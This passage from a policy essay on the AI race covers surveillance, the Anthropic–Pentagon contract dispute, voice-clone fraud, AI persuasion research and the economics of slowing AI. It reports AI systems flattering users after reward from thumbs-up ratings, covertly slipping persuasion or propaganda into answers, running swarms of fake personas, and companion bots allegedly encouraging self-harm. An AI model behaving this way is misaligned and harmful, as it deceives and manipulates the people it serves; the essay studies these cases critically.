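The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the loose 10% level. Although the weather is random, police purchases of AI are not, so cities that bought more may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such differences and found no evidence that they explained the result. They do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

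Their results suggest that surveillance can also contribute to the race, because a state that buys AI to control its citizens may end up with a stronger AI industry. Firms that won police contracts after unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### When one company refuses

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested what happens when one competitor refuses.

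In January, Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic already served the military and supported foreign intelligence work, but it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI could turn scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and that this was legal only because the law had not caught up.

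The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the terms. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company inside military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It has a point, because Anthropic is not an elected body. But if the department had no interest in mass surveillance, the prohibition would hardly have constrained it.

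The department threatened both to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused the department's demand on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then ordered the whole federal government to stop working with the company. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

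By then the department had another supplier, OpenAI, which had announced its own agreement on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. The contract let the department use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", according to the text reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI said that mass domestic surveillance was one of its red lines. After widespread criticism, the company added stricter terms on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the new terms rule out domestic surveillance of US persons, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the system.

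OpenAI accepted the general wording that Anthropic had refused, but publicly claimed much the same limit on surveillance. Tech Policy Press found it perplexing that the department would punish one company for terms it then accepted from another. The details may explain part of the difference. Under the amended clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. An agency that gathered Americans' messages while looking for foreigners might argue that it had not done so intentionally. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* warns that US governments have previously stretched the word "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance.

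OpenAI is confident that its contract does not allow mass surveillance, and Boaz Barak said the department had not asked it to analyse bulk data on Americans. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the contract's first version left legitimate questions unanswered. According to TechRadar, he added that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI laboratories or intelligence agencies. There is no public evidence that the department used either company's models for mass surveillance of Americans, or planned to.

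Two courts have judged the government's response differently, partly because they applied different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case.

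The dispute supports part of the case against the race. A rival took the work almost immediately, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the department without advanced AI. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so other companies could see what refusing might cost.

But some safeguards survived the competition. OpenAI tightened its terms under public pressure and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's support. The government, rather than the market, imposed the worst penalty, and by November Anthropic had the top-ranked public model. A company with no rivals would have been harder to replace, but the government could have tried to compel it instead, as it had threatened to do.

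### Rules for companies or rules for governments?

Countries that regulate AI strictly can also spy heavily on their citizens. China vets chatbots before public release, yet several of the operations that Anthropic disrupted served Chinese security agencies. The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places but exempts national security. This suggests that the missing check may be on governments rather than on AI developers.

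I think this objection is mostly right for the United States. EFF sided with Anthropic but argued that contract negotiations between a company and the military are a poor way to protect privacy, and that Congress should protect it by law. If agencies needed a warrant for personal data they now buy, the limit would apply whichever model they used, and no AI company would have to slow down. The House passed a bill requiring this in 2024, but the Senate did not.

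The objection is weaker where governments ignore their own laws. Mali required a court order, but one consultant built a system to get around that requirement. In such countries, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left, but refusal matters less as open models improve.

Competition explains some of the fall in cost, because companies cut prices to win customers and release open models to weaken their rivals. A slower race since 2022 would probably have given legislatures more time to act before it became affordable to read everyone's messages. Slowing down now would not give them that time, because models that can read messages on this scale already exist and many governments have copies. It would do more to delay surveillance that today's models do badly, such as running a long investigation without supervision.

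Competition also explains why one company's refusal achieves so little, and a law that applied to every company could fix that. If Congress had banned supplying AI for mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI could not have offered looser terms than Anthropic, and the Defense Department would have had to ask Congress to change the law.

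## How does the race spread impersonation and manipulation?

The race spreads manipulation most clearly through chatbot training. Companies competing for users have a reason to reward chatbots for responses that users like, including flattery. The race's link to impersonation is weaker. Competition has made it cheap to fake a voice or a face, but most reported fraud still doesn't seem to depend on AI.

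"Identity manipulation" can mean faking who is speaking, as with a cloned voice or an invented person on social media. It can also mean changing what people believe or how they see themselves, which a chatbot can do without hiding that it is a chatbot.

### Cloned voices and faked pictures

A voice-cloning program learns how voices differ in pitch, accent and rhythm from recordings of many speakers. Given a short recording of someone new, it can read any text aloud in that person's voice. A criminal can take the recording from a video posted online and use the clone to phone one of the person's relatives and ask for money. Image generators can put a real person's face into a scene that never happened.

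*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI-generated voice as AI only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Brief training may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed listeners' brain responses but did not make them better at spotting fakes.

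*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone that fools strangers may not fool a partner or close friend. But a frightened parent on a bad phone line may be easier to fool than a calm volunteer in a study. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number is a better defence than listening carefully.

A sexual deepfake can hurt the person it shows even if nobody believes it is real. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk had restricted the image tools of his chatbot, Grok, after a wave of such images of women and children. Competition may have contributed to the spread of these images, because Musk's company had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals.

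### How much fraud involves AI?

In 2025, Americans filed more than 1 million reports of imposter scams with the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency (FTC, 2026). Reported losses rose by nearly 20%, to $3.5 billion. Reports of criminals posing as government agencies rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which criminals can write without AI.

| Agency | Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 |
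|---|---|---|
| FTC | All fraud | About $16 billion |
| FTC | Imposter scams | $3.5 billion |
| FBI | All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| FBI | Government impersonation | $798 million |
| FBI | Any complaint that mentions AI | $893 million |

The categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some losses twice. PPC Land reported that the FBI counted AI separately for the first time. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the losses. Their losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the overall average. That doesn't show that AI makes a scam more profitable, because about 70% of the AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, where victims tend to lose a lot with or without AI.

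The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is likely, since a victim who falls for a cloned voice may never learn that it was fake. Even if the true share were five times as large, AI would be involved in only about a fifth of the losses.

Slowing the development of frontier AI would do little to reduce this kind of fraud, because a criminal can clone a voice with a small specialised program, and people have already downloaded many of those.

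### Crowds of invented people

One person can also use AI to imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in Science in 2026, describes how this might work. The paper makes an argument rather than reporting measurements, and it calls its account of the harms "conditional claims".

In their account, an operator creates thousands of invented people, each with a name, a history and a memory of earlier conversations. The AI agents behind them join different online communities, learn the local slang and post at irregular hours. They push the same message in different words, see which version gets the best response and spread that one. Older networks of fake accounts often posted identical text, which platforms could search for, but these accounts would be much harder to spot.

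The deception works because people reasonably give more weight to a view that many others seem to have reached independently. If 100 accounts agree but one operator controls 90 of them, a reader is seeing at most 11 independent opinions. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that operators could flood the web with invented chatter so that future AI models learn from it. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose hundreds of duplicate sites have few human readers and seem meant mainly for web crawlers to read.

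In the best-known earlier campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits on such human-run campaigns. AI would certainly make posts cheaper to produce, but a swarm of AI-run accounts would still have to find an audience.

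They also note that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring social networks advertising revenue, which gives the networks a reason to tolerate some of these accounts. This competition for attention is between social networks, not frontier developers.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a conversation. Most talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

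Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructing the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

Training a model for persuasion also worked. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift someone's opinion, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This raised a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, as good as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scoring model was based on GPT-4o, so the small model still relied on a larger one. But using ten times more computing power in a model's original training added only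 1.6 points, so restricting the largest models would probably do little to limit persuasion.

The gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains, because telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. More likely, models get more facts wrong when they produce many of them quickly.

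Personal data may make AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people hold short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender and politics. With those details, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. If the human had a 50% chance, GPT-4's chance would be about 65%. Without the details, GPT-4 did not clearly beat people, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

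This study, whose final version appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, suggests personal data is crucial. But in the far larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal details added only about 0.4 points on average. I put more weight on the larger study, although its conversations were less like a formal debate.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' sense that a partner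 had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

Chatbots can also affect what people do. In one of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to a chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot mostly got sympathisers to act rather than converting opponents.

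### Does persuasion work outside experiments?

People in these studies were paid to talk to a chatbot about a chosen subject, which few do for long in ordinary life. The effects also fade. In the study that tested AI against debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a more realistic test. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use a custom chatbot as an everyday assistant. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

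The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the open conversation. In a yes-or-no vote, the open conversation would move the result by roughly 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by roughly 1, which could easily be chance. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Those who did usually got a brief mention instead of a sustained argument.

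Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Competition is a safeguard, since a company that slips propaganda into its chatbot's answers could lose customers to one that doesn't. Merging the leading developers would weaken that safeguard.

A determined company might have a larger effect than the experiment found, because Velez and colleagues covered one issue, kept the persuasion restrained, and changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. They also note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But the obvious ways to increase the effect would make the manipulation easier to detect. In May 2025, for example, it was easy to notice when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

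### Flattery as a product

People can enjoy an AI model's flattery and have no wish to switch to a competitor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it praise users too readily, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more flattering. The update added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction, so it can't show whether the advice later turned out well.

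Before OpenAI released the update, the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to choose between the users' approval and the experts' vague doubts. It released the update, then began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals, and a monopoly could make the same mistake, since it would also want satisfied customers. But a company that might lose users to a competitor has more reason to trust the popularity figures over a tester's hunch. The quick withdrawal is evidence against blaming competition, and OpenAI also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

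Ordinary updates may have side effects besides flattery. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show why.

### Companion chatbots and Character.AI

A companion chatbot is a language model that plays a character written by the company or a user, such as a boyfriend or someone from a television series. It is always available and seldom responds impatiently, so a lonely person may come to trust what it says about them more than what anyone else says. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions.

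Character.AI became one of the most popular of these services, with more than 20 million monthly users, according to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General. The complaint alleges that the service encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation. Families brought similar cases, the first over a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot. In January, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of these cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The filings contain no admission of liability, and the settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the harm.

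The company's origins somewhat support the argument about racing. Its founders were Google engineers who, according to the families' lawyers, left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had developed. If so, Google's caution only delayed the product. Google rehired both men in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

Character.AI's finances suggest that holding users' attention does not by itself bring in much money. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of the court papers, the company spent about $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its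 monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. With 20 million users, it spent about 50 cents per user on computing each month and took in at most 27 cents.

Each message costs a chatbot company money, so a subscriber who chats for hours can be less profitable than one who chats briefly. Advertising changes that incentive because longer conversations have room for more ads. Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. A struggling company may therefore have more reason to keep people talking than one that earns enough from subscriptions.

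To save money, Character.AI had also stopped developing its own models and begun adapting open-weight ones. By then it was not a frontier developer, so a speed limit on frontier development would not have covered it, although the race helped supply the models it adapted. OpenAI, a frontier developer, faces similar lawsuits, including one over the death of a 16-year-old. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

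The mounting lawsuits led Character.AI to announce in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. After the bankruptcy filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI announced in December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

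### Does demand limit misinformation?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a 2023 essay that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people get their news from sources they know. More falsehoods, or better ones, should therefore have little effect unless people want them.

Later evidence mostly supports this view of politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting. In their own experiment, the share about the midterms was 0.7%.

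The argument is much weaker for fraud, because the criminal contacts the victim. If a scammer calls 10,000 people with a cloned voice and fools one in a thousand, ten people lose money, however sensibly the rest behave. Relying on trusted sources doesn't protect people when the scammer imitates one. Demand is part of the problem with companion chatbots, because users seek them out and return every day.

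### What targeted laws have achieved

The United States and the EU have laws against some kinds of synthetic media. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That should help victims, but the removal rule has been in force for only six months, which is too short to tell whether the law has reduced the number of images.

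The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and to mark synthetic media so that software can recognise it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one. Most of these duties apply only from August 2026. They should help honest publishers and the platforms that check for marks, but criminals can use tools that don't add them. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

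The FTC's Impersonation Rule, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or business. Quartz (2026) reported that the agency brought twelve cases and recovered more than $70 million in about two years. That equals about 2% of the losses Americans reported from imposter scams in 2025 alone.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors to take breaks. It doesn't require a general test for flattery. A common rule could require every large chatbot company to run such a test before each release and publish the result, so that parents and customers could compare products.

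## What would slower development cost in innovation?

Slower development would postpone whatever good advanced AI can do, and the greatest harm would probably be deaths that better medicine could have prevented. The amount of harm would depend on what a rule slows. A limit on new frontier models would still let doctors and businesses use the models they already have, while requiring permission for each use would delay benefits that existing models could bring now.

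### The case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean that about 15 million people die who could have been saved. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder". That is unfair to people who want to slow AI to prevent other deaths, but he is right that a delay has victims, even though nobody could identify them.

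Delay also costs income, because growth compounds. Suppose AI raised economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. A one-year delay would leave a country about 7% poorer in every later year than it would have been without the delay. A rule that permanently lowered growth would cost more. An economy growing at 3% a year is 4.4 times as large after 50 years, compared with 2.7 times at 2%. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* that over long periods such differences outweigh most other things a government might care about. He also wants growth to be sustainable, so his argument doesn't justify risking civilisation for faster growth.

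Regulators cannot foresee what people will do with a general-purpose technology. In the early 1960s, people joked that the laser was a solution looking for a problem. It later became essential to eye surgery and to the cables that carry the internet. If an agency had demanded proof of the laser's value at the start, it would have had little evidence to assess.

Permission requirements also favour the status quo because they give even honest and competent officials a reason to refuse too often. If an official approves a product that kills 100 people, the victims' families will know whom to blame, but if the official delays a product that would have saved 1,000, the families of those people will probably never find out that the product could have saved them.

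Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society can usually deal with problems as they appear. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman for the institute, describes the proposed ban as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

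The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar case. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), published two days after the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, argued that there are better ways to address the risks than shutting down innovation. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill must survive the president's veto. He hopes this will push members who want strict rules towards lighter ones that address the main concerns. In the Washington Examiner, Londono also warned that rigid rules could stifle AI before people fully understand its benefits. An essay in Lawfare adds that a misguided early rule could permanently change the direction of AI development.

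These arguments are strongest for products whose failures are small and reversible, because people can correct a mistake afterward. Thierer himself makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. So he and the critics of the race disagree less about the principle than about whether there is such a case against frontier AI.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

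*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how much they value extra consumption once they are rich.

Jones starts with the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000. The average person consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Suppose advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. That risk is equivalent to losing 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is larger than the loss, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and they should stop immediately.

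In general, it is worth continuing as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where δ is the annual risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. At a 1% risk, people should stop when *v* reaches 10.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because another holiday matters less to someone who already takes ten, and that person would lose more by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it. If today's consumption is 1, then *v* = 6 + ln *c* in the first case and *v* = 7*c* − 1 in the second. For *v* to reach 10, consumption must grow to about 55 times today's level in the first case, but only 1.57 times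 in the second.

| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of AI-driven growth | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In Jones's model, people who still value extra money as they get richer should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while people with γ = 2 should stop after less than five years. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration, but the results show how much the decision depends on a preference that engineers cannot measure by studying AI.

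In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI, and asks how high that risk would have to be to outweigh the benefits. He also includes the possibility that AI improves medicine. The last column assumes that AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
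|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. But longer life raises it a great deal, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years, and extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does. The case for speed is therefore much stronger when it is based on curing diseases than on getting rich.

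But Jones compares using the AI with never using it. A slower pace offers a third choice of using it later, when it may be safer. Jones acknowledges that this could be best while safety research is still reducing the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model, and its corrected calculations show that pausing for a time is best under some assumptions.

### When should superintelligence arrive?

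Bostrom takes up the question of timing directly. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy whenever

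(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone. That is true for any risk below 97%.

The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years and on valuing all of them equally. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in some versions, the limit would be about 44% even with the 1,400 years.

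The choice is more realistic if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. I calculated these examples using Bostrom's formula for the best delay.

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
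| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety research reduces it steadily but not quickly. Waiting is usually pointless if the research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

The formula also gives a level of risk at which to stop waiting, which is about 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. At that level, another year of research would save almost 2% of people from a failed launch. But in the model 2.5% of people die of other causes each year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting another year would lose roughly as many people as it saved.

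I think the 2.5% figure overstates the harm of waiting. It gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that a child is as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. With that rate, the formula gives about 6% as the level of risk at which to stop waiting. That threshold would rise a little during the wait, as the people now alive grew older, but the 9.4-year delay in the table would still nearly double.

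Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is a good reason to save a pause for late in development, if developers can be relied on to take it. Bostrom notes that a leading developer can pause alone only while it stays ahead, and that today's leads are a few months at most.

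### Who counts?

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Among them, the old and the sick have the most to gain from speed, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer system. Counting future generations as well changes how long it is best to wait.

Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from other causes, so that a year's delay would let 0.76% of the people now alive die. If only people now alive count, and each life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Now suppose future people count equally too, and ten of them will live for every person alive today unless humanity dies out first. Extinction would then mean the loss of 11 times as many lives, but the delay would lose no more than before, so it would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only 0.07 points. Bostrom himself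 acknowledges that if future people count, even very long delays could be best, as he argued in 2003.

Jones seems to find the opposite, but the two results are compatible. When he gives more weight to the future and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with γ = 3. That is because his alternative is never to use AI, which would deny longer lives to every later generation as well. When AI brings no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. Someone who cares about future generations has strong reasons not to ban a life-extending technology forever, but also to wait until it is safer.

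Bostrom's method has a moral problem even if only living people count. He notes that the risk in his formula could also represent the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. By that arithmetic, killing 97% of people for certain would be acceptable if the other 3% could then live slightly more than 1,400 years. Most people would refuse, so they must care about something besides average life expectancy.

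The mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom stresses in the paper's online preface that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best-known evidence that regulation harms innovation in technology comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimated from these changes that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers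 get from apps by 32%.

Some of the missing apps would have succeeded. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. This supports Thierer's point about foresight, since developers could not predict which apps would fail and drop only those.

But a response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, which may have caused much of the decline. In March 2018, before the law took effect, more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple's store, where European users had the same rights, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and had been shrinking at a similar rate before. Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps exempt from the law, because it applied to any app with European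 users.

I would not rely on the one-third figure, but the law probably did remove some apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, also by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Studies of venture capital are more convincing because they compare Europe with places where the GDPR mattered less. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, the monthly number of deals in EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was 34% for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months.

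NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a follow-up study with Mario Leccese, examined 97,717 deals. It reports that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, while those made by European investors showed no statistically significant fall. The fall in American-led deals also became smaller over time. Unfamiliar rules may have partly deterred American investors, which would make the loss of investment real but less permanent than the first study suggested.

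### France's fiftieth employee

French companies face many more labour rules once they have 50 employees. For example, they must set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* uses this threshold to study how the prospect of regulation affects companies not yet subject to it.

The share of companies that innovate, as measured by patents, drops sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size might differ from others in some other way, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's products rose for reasons outside its control. Companies usually responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently to avoid growing large enough for the rules to apply.

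Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules have the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The national figure depends on the model, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the dip near the threshold. The rules reduced incremental innovation but had no measurable effect on the most original patents. A company that expects to pay the cost of crossing the threshold has a reason to pursue an innovation large enough to justify it.

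Regulation does not always reduce innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite research in which stronger job protection increased it, perhaps because workers put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't easily dismiss them afterwards. In a summary of their findings, they add that the French rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

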